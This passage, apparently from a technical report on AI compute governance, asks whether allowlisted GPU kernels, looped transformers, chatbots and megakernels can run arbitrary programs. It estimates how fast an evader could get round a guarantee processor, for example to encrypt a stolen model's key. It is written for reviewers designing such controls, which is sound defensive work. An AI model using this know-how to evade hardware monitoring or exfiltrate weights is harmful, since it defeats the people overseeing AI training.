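Peercy and colleagues built two compilers. The first, for a small language of their own called ISL, ran on existing hardware and drew 512 × 512 images at 4.6 to 12.5 frames per second on a Silicon Graphics workstation. The second handled all of the RenderMan Shading Language, then the standard for film effects, but needed two additions to OpenGL. One was a wider range of numbers, because ordinary OpenGL limited every value to between 0 and 1. The other let the hardware use computed values as positions in a texture. Peercy and colleagues simulated the extended hardware in software and compared the results with those of Pixar's commercial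 renderer in more than 2,000 tests. The images typically looked alike, with some expected differences. Because the hardware was simulated, the RenderMan experiment is evidence about what the operations can express, not about speed.

They measured the work in pixels filled, which lets us estimate the number of passes. The ISL images took 1.2 to 4.3 million pixels, equivalent to about 5 to 16 passes over the full image. The RenderMan images took 144 to 500 million, or about 550 to 1,900 passes. The true counts were probably higher, since many passes covered only part of the image. Olano's *Multi-Pass Shading* gives an upper limit for ISL of one pass per statement, and shows the compiler fitting a five-statement cartoon shader into four passes.

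With a limited number range and no computed addresses, the fixed operations supported only a restricted language. Adding two general-purpose features, neither of which looks dangerous by itself, made the language complete. The example list already has both features, in its floating-point numbers and its table lookup. Reviewers should therefore repeat the test on the whole list whenever they add a kernel, rather than examine only the new one.

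### The cost of a launch

The time needed to start a kernel limits how fast a composed program can run when each step depends on the one before. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues measured this delay on an H100 in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, using a dummy kernel that only recorded the time and slept. Each launch took about 2.1 microseconds when the host issued it in the usual way, and about 1.3 microseconds as part of a CUDA graph. The chip could therefore run at most about 480,000 dependent launches per second, or 770,000 with graphs, even if the kernels themselves took no time.

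Later measurements agree fairly well. Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, split a small language model into separate kernels on an H100 and replayed them as a graph. The whole chip sat idle for about a microsecond between kernels, which added 50 to 100 microseconds over the 80 boundaries in each step. They could hide most of this idle time with programmatic dependent launch, which lets a kernel prepare while the previous one is still finishing. This feature uses instructions inside the kernels, so reviewers can see whether the approved ones use it. If they do, the ceiling is higher than 770,000, so a designer should not rely on that figure as a firm limit.

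The host can submit long chains of kernels quickly, so it is not the bottleneck. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) reports tests of graphs containing chains of up to 2,000 kernels on an A40, an older NVIDIA GPU. With CUDA 13.0, the host took 1.9 microseconds to submit a graph with one kernel and 5.9 microseconds to submit one with 2,000. With CUDA 11.8, submitting the 2,000-kernel graph took 209 microseconds. The commands for replaying 2,000 launches took only 2,216 bytes in CUDA 13.0 because the host had uploaded the details beforehand. A guarantee processor that monitors commands sent to the chip would have to inspect that upload, since the replay commands are far too short to describe each launch.

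At 1.3 microseconds per launch, the 288 launches of a 32-bit addition take about 0.37 milliseconds. An ordinary processor core does the same addition in less than a nanosecond. Batching raises throughput because one launch can compute hundreds of thousands of independent gates. Each gate moves about eight bytes, because the kernel reads a, b and the 1 and writes the result. At 3 terabytes per second, that allows about 4×10¹¹ gates, or 1.3 billion additions, per second. The host processor in the earlier example, at 10¹² operations per second, would still be about 770 times faster.

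Functional completeness therefore does not by itself threaten a rule that limits only large training runs, because an evader who had to build everything from gates would do better to use only the hosts.

Gates are still fast enough to encrypt a 32-byte key, which takes about 1,600 operations by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. If each operation took as many launches as a 32-bit addition, a thief would need about 460,000 launches, which take 0.6 seconds. Some steps of the cipher need more gates than an addition, but even with a hundred times as many launches, encryption would take only about a minute.

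## Testing whether data can act as the program

Fixing the sequence of GEMM launches would stop the host from building a circuit one launch at a time. The guarantee processor would accept only one series of launches, with fixed shapes and addresses, and the host could only fill the memory and rerun the series. But the host could still run arbitrary programs if the series treated part of its data as instructions.

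Ordinary processors work this way. A CPU's wiring never changes. In each cycle, the same circuits fetch an instruction from memory, carry it out, and leave the memory in a new state for the next cycle.

Two kernels from the example list, table lookup and argmax, are enough to make data act as a small program. The host writes a table that represents "state i leads to state j" by putting a 1 at position j of row i and zeros elsewhere in the row. Table lookup fetches row i, argmax returns j, and j becomes the index for the next lookup. If state 0 leads to 1, 1 leads to 2 and 2 leads back to 0, repeating the two launches cycles through the three states. A different table makes the same kernels follow a different sequence. However, a table for r states has r² entries, so 80 gigabytes of 16-bit numbers can describe only about 200,000 states, equivalent to less than 18 bits of memory.

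A useful computer has to read and write its memory by address, because listing every possible state in advance would take too much memory. Reviewers of a fixed launch sequence should therefore check whether a stored value can determine which addresses the kernels read and write, and which of two results they keep. They should also check whether the host can feed the output back in as input.

### One instruction in a loop

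*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) showed that a transformer can meet all of these conditions. Each transformer layer has an attention half, which moves information between columns of numbers, and a feedforward half, which transforms each column separately. The feedforward half uses matrix multiplications and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Giannou and colleagues worked out the weights by hand instead of training them, and used the network's output as its next input.

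Their simplest machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ a, b, c. It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c; otherwise it continues with the next line. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is Turing-complete. For example, three lines add x to y, using a spare cell z that starts at 0. Each line's jump target is the next line, so the program goes there whether or not it jumps.

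1. SUBLEQ x, z makes z equal to −x.
2. SUBLEQ z, y makes y equal to y + x.
3. SUBLEQ z, z sets z back to 0.

The input is a matrix with three groups of columns. The scratchpad columns hold the current instruction, the numbers it works on and a program counter, which is the address of the instruction to run. The memory columns hold the program's data, and the command columns hold the program itself, with three addresses per instruction.

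Every column also contains its own address in binary, written with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. To read from an address, attention multiplies it entry by entry with each column's address and adds up the products. With 1,024 columns, addresses have ten bits, so the matching column scores 10 and a column whose address differs in one bit scores 8. If the network multiplies the scores by ten before applying softmax, a column that differs in one bit gets only about two billionths of the matching column's weight.

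Giannou and colleagues' design uses nine layers to run one SUBLEQ instruction, with up to two attention heads (separate attention operations) in each layer. Turkcan counts ten layers in the same design. The layers fetch the instruction, read the two numbers, subtract, write the result, update the program counter and remove small errors. A program ends with an instruction that jumps to itself and changes nothing, so extra passes through the layers don't affect the result.

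Giannou and colleagues point out that without the loop, the network would have to grow with the number of lines of code. To run the loop, the host only has to pass the address of the last output as the next input.

The example list has SiLU instead of ReLU, but SiLU can replace it. SiLU(20x)/20 matches ReLU(x) to within about two billionths at every whole number, and GEMM's scale factors can multiply and divide by 20.

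### Loom's eight layers

Turkcan built Loom on the same plan, with 22 instructions in eight layers. All the instructions use the same subtraction. Addition, b + c, becomes b − (−c), and copying c becomes c − 0, so the network only has to prepare the right pair of numbers for each instruction.

The standard version works on a matrix of 155 rows and 1,024 columns. It has 32 scratchpad columns, 64 memory columns that each hold one 8-bit number, and room for 928 instructions. For example, if column 40 contains 7 and column 41 contains 5, the instruction ADD 40, 41 in column 100 adds the 5 to the 7.

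| Layer | What it does | Result for ADD 40, 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch | Finds the column whose address matches the program counter and copies its instruction to the scratchpad | The counter is 100, so the scratchpad receives ADD, 40 and 41 |
| 2. Decode | Reads the operands, recognises the instruction and prepares two numbers for the subtraction | 7 and −5 |
| 3. Indirect access | Follows a pointer or searches memory, if the instruction calls for it, and cleans up the two numbers | Still 7 and −5 |
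| 4. Subtract | Subtracts the second number from the first | 7 − (−5) = 12 |
| 5. Write | Sends the result to the column with the matching address | Column 40 now contains 12 |
| 6. Branch | Works out whether to jump, and adds 1 to the counter | No jump; the next address is 101 |
| 7. Select | Chooses between the jump target and the next address | The counter becomes 101 |
| 8. Correct | Rounds the memory and the counter back to exactly +1 and −1 | Small errors disappear |

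Four of the layers (subtract, branch, select and correct) use no attention. They make decisions by using a pair of ReLUs to test whether a number has reached a threshold. For any integer t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 when t is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

The subtraction layer uses three such pairs for each bit of the result. To find the bit worth P (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), it takes that bit and the lower bits of each number and computes the difference, D. The bit is 1 if D lies between −P and −1 or between P and 2P − 1. In the example, 7 ends in 0111 and −5 ends in 1011. For the bit worth 8, D is 7 − 11 = −4, so the bit is 1, which matches the correct result, 12 (1100 in binary). Turkcan checked the layer on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs.

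Loom also passed 111 tests of whole instructions and programs, 50 of which were programs compiled from C. Its results matched those of an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions. The demonstrations include a program that sorts eight numbers, the game Snake, a simple 3D shooting game and a Sudoku solver. The Sudoku solver runs on a version of Loom with fewer columns but more memory.

Loom's compiler puts the program into the input, so all programs use the same weights for a given matrix size. An allowlist that approved Loom's kernels, its launch sequence and the hash of its weights would still let the host run any program that fits.

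### What one instruction costs

Loom applies its 4.7 million parameters to 1,024 columns. At two operations per parameter per column, one pass takes about 9.6×10⁹ operations, and attention adds perhaps a quarter to that. Each pass executes one 8-bit instruction, such as an addition, which the chip could do directly in one operation. Hence the earlier slowdown figure of 10¹⁰. For multiplication the slowdown exceeds 10¹¹, because Loom needs 24 passes to multiply two 8-bit numbers.

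Turkcan measured about 10 milliseconds per pass, or 100 instructions per second, on an RTX 4080, a gaming GPU. Snake takes about 84 passes, or 0.8 seconds, to advance by one move. The shooting game takes about 500 passes, or five seconds, per update.

A data-centre chip sustaining 4×10¹⁴ operations per second could do the arithmetic for a pass in about 25 microseconds. But the eight layers would take around 50 launches if built from the example list. At 1.3 microseconds per launch, a pass would take 65 microseconds, which allows about 15,000 instructions per second. Building an 8-bit addition from NAND gates takes 72 launches, and so about the same time, but only a few hundred operations. An evader who can choose the launch sequence therefore has little reason to use Loom, which matters mainly when the designer has fixed the sequence.

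The figure of 10¹⁰ is for one design and is not a lower limit. About 99.9% of Loom's weights are zero. Turkcan wrote a version for web browsers that uses only the 8,000 or so nonzero weights, which would reduce a pass to roughly 1.6×10⁷ operations. An ordinary GEMM kernel can't skip the zeros, but a host that controls shapes could still save work. For example, the layers that update the program counter only need to process the scratchpad.

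Another design is much smaller. *Field Notes* (2026), from the AI company Percepta, announces that Christos Tzamos and colleagues built a computer inside a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps. According to Turkcan, it is an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that web browsers can run, and has seven layers that work on columns of only 36 numbers. The program arrives as input tokens. The transformer then writes out a growing record of the computation and reads earlier values from it as needed.

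Searching the record normally takes longer as it grows, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Tzamos's attention heads use only two numbers per token, so each token is a point on a plane. The best match for any query lies on the outer boundary of these points, called the convex hull. Percepta's published code stores this boundary and searches it in about log n steps for n tokens.

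An evader limited to the example list would lose this advantage, because the approved attention kernel compares the query with every token. With 36 numbers per token and seven layers, each new token would require about 1,000 operations for every earlier token. Once the record reaches a million tokens, each new token would require about 10⁹ operations.

Like gates, interpreters that process one small number at a time are too slow to threaten a limit on large training runs, because these figures are all far above the hosts' break-even slowdown of 400. But they are fast enough to encrypt a small secret, such as a 32-byte key. That takes roughly 1,600 operations, which would run in about a tenth of a second at 15,000 instructions per second if each needed one instruction. Loom would need many more instructions in practice, partly because its 64 bytes of data memory can't hold the 256-byte lookup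 table that AES software often uses.

### Instructions that do more work

The slowdown is large because each instruction does little. Giannou and colleagues also designed a more general instruction, FLEQ, which applies a function to two blocks of memory, stores the result in a third, and jumps if a chosen value is zero or negative. The functions come from a set built into the network, which can include a whole matrix multiplication. The network has nine layers plus as many as the deepest function needs.

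Fetching an instruction and deciding where to jump take about the same number of operations whether the instruction adds two bytes or multiplies two large matrices. In Loom, this overhead is 10¹⁰ operations. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 1.37×10¹¹ operations, so the same overhead would slow it by a factor of only 1.07.

That is too optimistic for a machine that moves its data by attention, because it copies a matrix by multiplying the entire memory by another matrix that selects the right columns. If the memory has 24,576 columns, enough to hold six matrices of the size being copied, each copy takes six times as many operations as the useful multiplication. Two reads and a write could slow the computation by a factor of 10 to 20. A table lookup would make the same copies without any arithmetic, so a fixed sequence that includes one could bring that factor much closer to 1.

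FLEQ's other functions can include activation functions and square roots. Giannou and colleagues used such functions to construct a 13-layer looped transformer that follows instructions in its input to train a small neural network by gradient descent. Their construction is an existence proof, and they say it may not be the most efficient design.

Reviewers testing a fixed sequence should therefore look for the largest operation that a single instruction in the data can trigger. A sequence that never processes more than a few bytes per instruction is slow whatever the host writes into memory. The slowdown may be low enough for training once the data can direct large GEMMs.

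### A chatbot as the computer

Loom lets every column read from every other column. The attention kernels in chatbots usually apply a causal mask, so each token can only draw on the tokens before it. Loom's layout would fail with such a mask built in, because the scratchpad and the memory columns have to read from each other.

A chatbot feeds its output back to its input in a different way, by adding each token it produces to the text from which it produces the next. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proves that this feedback is enough to make an existing language model Turing-complete without changing its weights.

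The proof uses a Lag system, a simple model of computation from the 1960s whose memory is a string of symbols. At each step, the system looks at the first few symbols, finds the rule for that combination, adds the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. As it deletes symbols from the front, the ones it added at the end move forward and are eventually read.

Schuurmans and colleagues started from a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, which can imitate any other Turing machine. They translated it into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which depends on just two symbols. They then put all the rules into one system prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They gave the model this prompt with each rule's two symbols and checked that it answered correctly in all 2,027 cases. Every step of the computation is one of these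 cases, so the model can run any program.

The result depends on three conditions. The model has to give the same answer every time, so Schuurmans and colleagues always took its most likely token and fixed the random seeds. Something outside the model also has to store the string, show the model two symbols at a time and add each answer to the far end, whereas in an ordinary chat the answer comes directly after the text the model has just read. The third condition is that some rules, 16 in this case, produce two symbols instead of one. Without them, the string could never grow, and the system could only run programs that need no more space than their input.

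The method is extremely slow. For a string of n symbols, moving the Turing machine one cell to the left takes 2n calls to the model. Moving it one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls, because the string only travels in one direction and the system needs an elaborate series of signals to find the neighbour on the other side. For a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 calls and a move to the right takes 980,400, which would last over 11 days at one call per second.

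### Theorems about transformers

Other proofs construct a transformer for the purpose instead of using an existing one, and need far fewer tokens. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses the context window, the recent tokens that the model takes as input, as a Turing machine's memory. Each token records one tape symbol and the machine's current state. To produce the next token, attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest, and the feedforward half applies the machine's rule. The new token is added to the end of the window, and the oldest is dropped.

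A transformer of fixed size and fixed precision with a window of s tokens can solve the same problems as a Turing machine whose tape has s cells, up to a constant factor. Li and Wang point out that one such transformer can compute anything computable if the window is long enough and the prompt contains the program. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) also describes a single fixed transformer that computes different functions when only the prompt changes.

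Both proofs simplify attention by using hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token (or divides it equally if there is a tie). Real models use softmax, which gives every token some weight. As the text gets longer, the small weights on irrelevant tokens can add up and outweigh the right one.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that transformers with softmax attention are Turing-complete. Softmax is bad at picking out one token from a long text, but it is good at taking averages, which lets it compare counts. The proof uses this to imitate a counter machine, which stores everything in a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. The transformer's tokens record these changes, and attention compares how often each counter has gone up and down. The proof assumes that attention scores grow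 with the logarithm of the text's length. For arbitrary inputs, the transformer also needs information about the distance between tokens, without which it can't even recognise palindromes.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, report that the construction by Jiang and colleagues, which stores data in counters, needs a number of tokens that grows exponentially with the length of the computation. Their own transformer uses softmax and rounded numbers and needs only a constant number of tokens per Turing-machine step. Its internal values are all −1, 0 or 1, so rounding causes little error. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. However, longer computations require a slightly deeper and wider network.

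| Proof | Attention | What has to grow for larger computations | Model calls or tokens for t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans and colleagues | As in an existing model | A string stored outside the model | Up to about t·n³, for a string of n symbols |
| Li and Wang | Hardmax | The context window, in proportion to the memory s | About t·s |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax with scaled scores | The context and the numerical precision | Exponential in t |
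| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax with rounding | The context, plus depth and width logarithmically | About t |

Brösamle and Eckstein also let the model periodically replace its earlier text with a summary, so the context only has to hold the program's current memory instead of a record of every step. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. With summaries, the models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text became too long.

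Most of these theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that a particular chatbot has them. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on some tasks they can perform in theory. This limitation hardly matters if the host can load its own weights, because it can load weights that someone has worked out by hand.

If the allowlist also fixes the weights, the most relevant evidence comes from Schuurmans and colleagues, who tested a model that Google had trained for general use. They expect almost all released language models to have the same ability, but had verified only one. Even a list that allows only one chatbot, with approved kernels and weights and the usual launch sequence, may therefore permit any computation in principle. With ordinary decoding, however, the program and its data must fit in the context window unless the host stores them elsewhere and feeds them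 back.

The slowdown is similar to Loom's. A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 1.6×10¹⁰ operations per token, so the slowdown is at least 10¹⁰ if the model carries out at most one simple operation of the unapproved computation per token. This is too slow for training a large model.

Encrypting a key would take the chatbot 32,000 tokens if it needed 20 tokens for each of the 1,600 operations and made no mistakes. At 100 tokens per second, that is a little over five minutes. Blocking the feedback would prevent this, but it would also limit the chatbot to one token per prompt.

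## Reviewing kernels that take instructions or control parameters

Loom builds an interpreter out of ordinary model operations, but the result is extremely slow. Some of the kernels that companies use to serve language models are designed as interpreters and run fast. An interpreter kernel reads a list of instructions from device memory and carries them out, so a reviewer can learn little from its hash about what it will compute.

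### One kernel for a whole model

An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are small processors that work independently. With ordinary kernels, every SM usually has to finish its share of one kernel before any SM can start the next, and each launch adds a microsecond or two. A megakernel avoids most of this waiting because the host launches it once, and each SM then works through a list of small jobs, such as computing one block of a matrix product.

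*ThunderMLA* (Spector, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) puts this list in an "instruction tensor", an array of numbers that the host passes to the kernel like any other data. One of the megakernel's two operations computes attention over part of a text, and the other combines the partial results. Each operation has an opcode, a number that identifies it in the list. On a batch of four prompts of very different lengths, ThunderMLA took 41 microseconds and FlashMLA took 52. FlashMLA is a version by the AI company DeepSeek that uses two separate kernels. Most of the other tests showed gains of about 20 to 35%. The underlying template accepts any simple kernel as a new operation.

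Later that year, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, ran a whole model, Llama-3.2-1B, as one megakernel with seven instructions:

1. Normalise the token's vector and compute the inputs to attention.
2. Compute attention, or part of it if the text is long.
3. Combine partial attention results.
4. Apply a GEMM to the attention output and add the layer's input.
5. Normalise, apply two GEMMs, put one result through SiLU and multiply it by the other.
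6. Apply the layer's last GEMM and add the result to the vector.
7. Normalise and compute a score for every possible next token.

The host writes a list of these instructions for each SM in advance and can reuse it for hundreds of tokens. Since there are no kernel boundaries to guarantee that an instruction's inputs are ready, the megakernel keeps an array of counters in device memory. Each instruction waits for certain counters to reach their target values before it starts, and adds 1 to a counter when it finishes. For example, instruction 5 produces its output in four chunks, each with its own counter, so instruction 6 can start on one chunk while other SMs compute the rest.

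On an H100, the megakernel produced tokens almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. One pass through the model took less than a millisecond.

### From demonstrations to a serving system

*We Bought the Whole GPU* describes the next version, which Spector, Juravsky and colleagues built for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It runs on eight GPUs and has nine instructions, some of which send results directly to other GPUs. The SMs on each GPU take the next instruction from a shared list whenever they are free, instead of following separate lists. This version processed 65,536 prompts with over 22% higher throughput than SGLang.

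*MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated the work with a compiler that turns models written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework, into megakernels. These megakernels ran 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast as vLLM and SGLang. MPK keeps a 352-byte description of each task in device memory, including its inputs, outputs and settings. A few SMs act as schedulers that hand out the tasks. They also admit new user requests and remove finished ones, which the host normally does. *Event Tensor* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) added better support for work whose size depends on the data, and *Fleet* (2026) adapted megakernels to GPUs made of several dies.

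By September 2026, the AI company Cohere had built a serving system around a megakernel for one of its own models. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes sixteen opcodes and a task format of 32 integers. The first integer is the opcode, and the others include the layer, the part of the output to compute, and the counters to wait for and update. The megakernel generates tokens, but ordinary kernels still process the prompts. On an H100, the megakernel generated tokens 1.58 times as fast as vLLM for a single request, and the whole system was 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast on real prompts in batches of up to eight.

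A model may not need an interpreter to run this fast, however. In November 2026, Qiang and colleagues reported splitting two megakernels into separate kernels, using the original code for each operation. They found that both megakernels lacked a safeguard, so an SM could read an updated counter but then read an old copy of the data from its own cache. A test that reproduced the Llama-1B megakernel's signalling did read stale data. After they corrected the megakernels, the separate kernels took 5.7% less time per token than the Llama-1B megakernel and came within 0.1% of the other one, VDCores. The separate kernels took 3.4% longer than the uncorrected Llama-1B megakernel.

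The company Together AI has moved away from megakernels. Its *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes AI agents that rewrite and merge a model's kernels. On NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU, the agents' version of Llama-3.2-1B generated 2,118 tokens per second, 28% more than a hand-written megakernel.

Leaving megakernels off an allowlist may therefore reduce speed only slightly, at least for small models. Qiang and colleagues split only megakernels that ran the 1B model for a single request, so their result may not apply to a system like Cohere's. In *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026), the best design used zero to four megakernels, depending on the model and the batch size. Avoiding interpreters also gives reviewers more work, because fast separate kernels tend to be specialised and each new version has a new hash.

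### What approving a megakernel approves

A reviewer who approves a megakernel approves every program that its instruction set can express. The hash covers the interpreter but not the instruction list, which the host can rewrite at any time. A different list might make the kernel stop halfway through the model and copy out the intermediate vectors, or feed the output of layer 3 into layer 10.

Even the seven large instructions of the Llama-1B megakernel can build any logic circuit if the host also chooses the weights. Suppose the token's vector stores bits as +1 for true and −1 for false. The mean of the squares is then 1, so normalisation leaves the vector practically unchanged when its learned factors are all 1. Instruction 5 computes products of the form SiLU(g)·u, where the weights make g and u any weighted sums of the vector's entries. For every number a,

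SiLU(a) − SiLU(−a) = a,

so SiLU(a)·b and SiLU(−a)·(−b) add up to exactly ab. Replacing b with a constant 1 gives a by itself. Instruction 6 can then add up the terms of

NAND(a, b) = (1 − a − b − ab) / 2

and subtract whatever value the output entry held before, which keeps every entry at +1 or −1.

One layer can compute many such gates in parallel, but gates that depend on each other need successive layers. The megakernel runs 16 layers in just under a millisecond, so it can compute about 16,000 gates per second in sequence, compared with about 770,000 for separate launches of small kernels. Large instructions therefore make bit-by-bit computation much slower, but they don't protect a small secret, because encrypting a 32-byte key would still take only about seven seconds if the right weights are already in memory.

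Megakernels also hide the launch sequence. The 388 launches per token in the example list become a single launch, and MPK needs only one for a whole series of requests. A guarantee processor that logs launches would record the same kernel starting, whatever the instruction list contained. It would have to read the list to get more information.

### Grading control parameters

Full interpreters are the extreme case, but almost every kernel lets its host control something. Reviewers can grade a kernel by tracing each launch argument, and each number the kernel loads from memory, to where the code uses it. A number is a control if it sets a loop's length, an address or the choice of a function, and ordinary data if it only enters the arithmetic. The kernel gets the same grade as its highest-graded control.

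| Grade | What the controls decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shapes | How much data the kernel processes | Addition on memory regions that the checker assigns |
| 2. Addresses | Where it reads and writes, as set by launch arguments | GEMM |
| 3. Computed indices | Where it reads or writes, as set by stored data | Table lookup, or scatter, which writes to computed positions |
| 4. Functions | Which operations it runs, either one at a time or as a list in a fixed order | A kernel with a mode flag, or the Llama-1B megakernel |
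| 5. Jumps | Which instruction it runs next, depending on stored data | An interpreter with conditional branches |

A host that can freely choose addresses can connect launches into a circuit, and computed indices let it avoid scanning a large memory. If a kernel has several functions to choose from, reviewers have to examine all of them, including those the declared workload never uses. If the program can jump, the number of steps depends on the data, so reviewers can no longer follow the program from beginning to end.

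On the example list, GEMM, addition, multiplication, SiLU, RMS normalisation and argmax belong in grade 2 rather than grade 1, because each takes addresses from the host. Table lookup belongs in grade 3. Attention could go in grade 2 or grade 3. A simple version takes the addresses of its three inputs, but many serving systems use paged attention, which stores earlier tokens in scattered blocks of memory and finds them through a table. That table is stored data, so paged attention gets grade 3.

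Small changes to a kernel can raise its grade. If the GEMM kernel had a flag for applying SiLU or some other function to its result, it would move up to grade 4. Reviewers could avoid this by asking for a separate kernel for each function they want to allow. They could also refuse kernels that scatter, since nothing on the example list needs to write to a computed position.

The grades describe what one launch can do, and a combination of low-graded kernels can do more. The example list has no kernel above grade 3, yet its kernels can be combined to express any circuit. A kernel in grade 4 or 5 matters mainly because it can run many steps without the host and that the checker can't observe.

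### Fixed lists and programs with jumps

The Llama-1B megakernel only moves forward through its instruction lists. Each list is an unrolled program stored as data, with a known number of instructions that each perform a substantial part of a model's computation. A checker that can read the list could therefore add up the operations before the kernel runs, or compare the instruction sequence with that of a declared model.

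VDCores, the other megakernel that Qiang and colleagues split up, is much closer to a general-purpose processor. *VDCores* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each SM into memory cores and compute cores that resemble small register machines, which are simple processors with a few named storage slots. The cores run micro-operations, such as loading a block of memory or multiplying one block of a matrix by a vector. They also have control instructions, including "loop" and "continue_if". In the paper's tests, throughput was 24% higher on average than with the best existing kernels and megakernels.

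He et al. also report that VDCores cuts the work of writing and specialising kernels by 90%, because programmers can recombine existing micro-operations for each new workload. If VDCores were on an allowlist, one approval could therefore cover many workloads that reviewers have never seen. The paper does not examine whether VDCores is Turing-complete. To judge this, reviewers would need to know which values "continue_if" can test and whether a program can compute its own addresses. If it can do both, VDCores belongs in grade 5.

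Some systems fall between these two. In Cohere's model, a router sends each token to eight of 128 feedforward networks, called experts. Each expert's workload is not known in advance, so the GPU writes the experts' tasks to a queue during the computation, and SMs take tasks until the queue is empty. The data determines how many tasks there are and which weights they use, but the host's fixed list still determines when each kind of operation can run. A reviewer can therefore calculate an upper limit on the work by assuming that every token uses the largest possible number of experts.

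MPK is harder to grade because its task graph has no cycles, but its schedulers restart the graph for each new token until all requests are finished. If the host can supply its own graph, these restarts could provide the repeated step and stopping condition that a Turing-complete system needs, without further launches. In that case, reviewers should put MPK in grade 5.

They should do the same with any megakernel that can write to its own instruction list. A task could overwrite a later instruction with one that depends on the data, so the list that runs might differ from the one a checker read before the launch.

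### Checking an instruction list before it runs

Signing each approved instruction list is one way to control an interpreter, but letting the host propose lists and having a program check them is more flexible. Jaber and Jaber (2026) built such a checker in *AutoMegaKernel* for a compiler that turns Llama-family models into megakernels. They designed it for ordinary engineering safety, so that AI coding agents could try faster schedules without hanging the GPU or corrupting results.

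In this format, each task specifies its operation, up to eight inputs and four outputs, the counters it waits for, and the one counter it raises when it finishes. The checker looks for two kinds of fault.

The first is deadlock, where tasks wait forever. To rule it out, the checker makes sure that

- every counter a task waits for has enough tasks raising it to reach the target,
- no chain of tasks waits in a circle, and
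- no SM's list puts a task before another one that it depends on.

The second is a race, where the result depends on which task finishes first. Suppose four tasks raise the same counter and a fifth starts when it reaches 3. The counter doesn't record which three have finished, so the fifth task might read the output of the one still running. The checker accepts this schedule only if the fifth task waits for the counter to reach 4. It also traces every read of an intermediate result back to the task that wrote it, and rejects the schedule if that task isn't certain to finish before the read.

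Jaber and Jaber tested the checker on 7,160 schedules: 360 from real models, 2,800 with one deliberate fault each, and 4,000 random graphs. A separate program, which used its own rules and simulated runs, classed 6,091 of the schedules as unsafe. The checker rejected all of those and accepted all 360 from real models. It processed about 5,150 schedules per second on an ordinary processor.

The total makes the result look stronger than it is. Judging by the figures, all 4,000 random graphs were unsafe, and random graphs are probably easier to reject than a schedule designed to look harmless. The tests with deliberate faults are more informative, but they cover only eight types of fault. Jaber and Jaber describe the checker as a set of graph checks and "not a mechanized proof". Using it also means trusting hand-written code, including the interpreter and the checker itself. If the interpreter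 failed to enforce the order of memory operations, as in the two megakernels that Qiang and colleagues corrected, a schedule could pass every check and still read stale data.

The bigger limitation for an allowlist is that the checker doesn't check what a schedule computes. A schedule for a stolen model can be as free of deadlocks and races as one for an approved model, and so can the NAND construction above, which needs only the usual schedule and different weights. In one test, the compiler accepted a variant of Qwen2, a model it doesn't support, and produced a megakernel whose outputs were wrong. An earlier check missed the problem because it examined the model's configuration file, which doesn't list some numbers that the model adds to its attention inputs.

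Reviewers could still build on AutoMegaKernel's checks. Every accepted schedule is a finite graph that lists each operation and the memory it reads and writes, and the schedule always finishes if the interpreter works correctly. This graph is close to the static compute graph that Petrie and Aarne want developers to declare, so a second program could compare it with an approved model or count its operations. In a data centre whose owner might break the rules, the guarantee processor would have to run both the checks and this second program, since AutoMegaKernel runs its checks on the host. It would also have to make sure the megakernel reads the same schedule that was checked.

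## Finding behaviour the reviewers did not intend

The tests so far have assumed that every approved kernel follows its specification exactly. But a real kernel may write outside its output array when an argument is too large, or round its results in a way that its formula leaves out. The hash still matches, because the fault was already in the machine code the reviewers approved.

### Weird machines

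The term "weird machine" goes back to a 2009 talk, according to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how attackers learned to chain together pieces of a program's own code by feeding it carefully chosen input. The input acts as a new program, with those pieces as its instructions. Bratus and colleagues regard a working attack as a constructive proof that a system can perform a computation its designers thought impossible. They also argue that trustworthiness is a property of the whole composed system, including its bugs, so a secure server that relies on a faulty library can't be trusted.

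Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) turned the idea into a definition. It describes the software a programmer meant to write as a finite-state machine, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. The actual program emulates this machine on a real processor. A processor state is "sane" if it represents a state of the intended machine, and "transitory" if it is a step between one sane state and the next. Every other state is "weird". The weird machine is the computer that results when the program's normal operations run on weird states.

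Whoever supplies the input can then program this machine, but must first discover what its instructions do. Dullien (2011) noted in earlier slides that most of these instructions crash the program, but that at any given moment most instructions would crash an ordinary processor too.

### One missing bounds check

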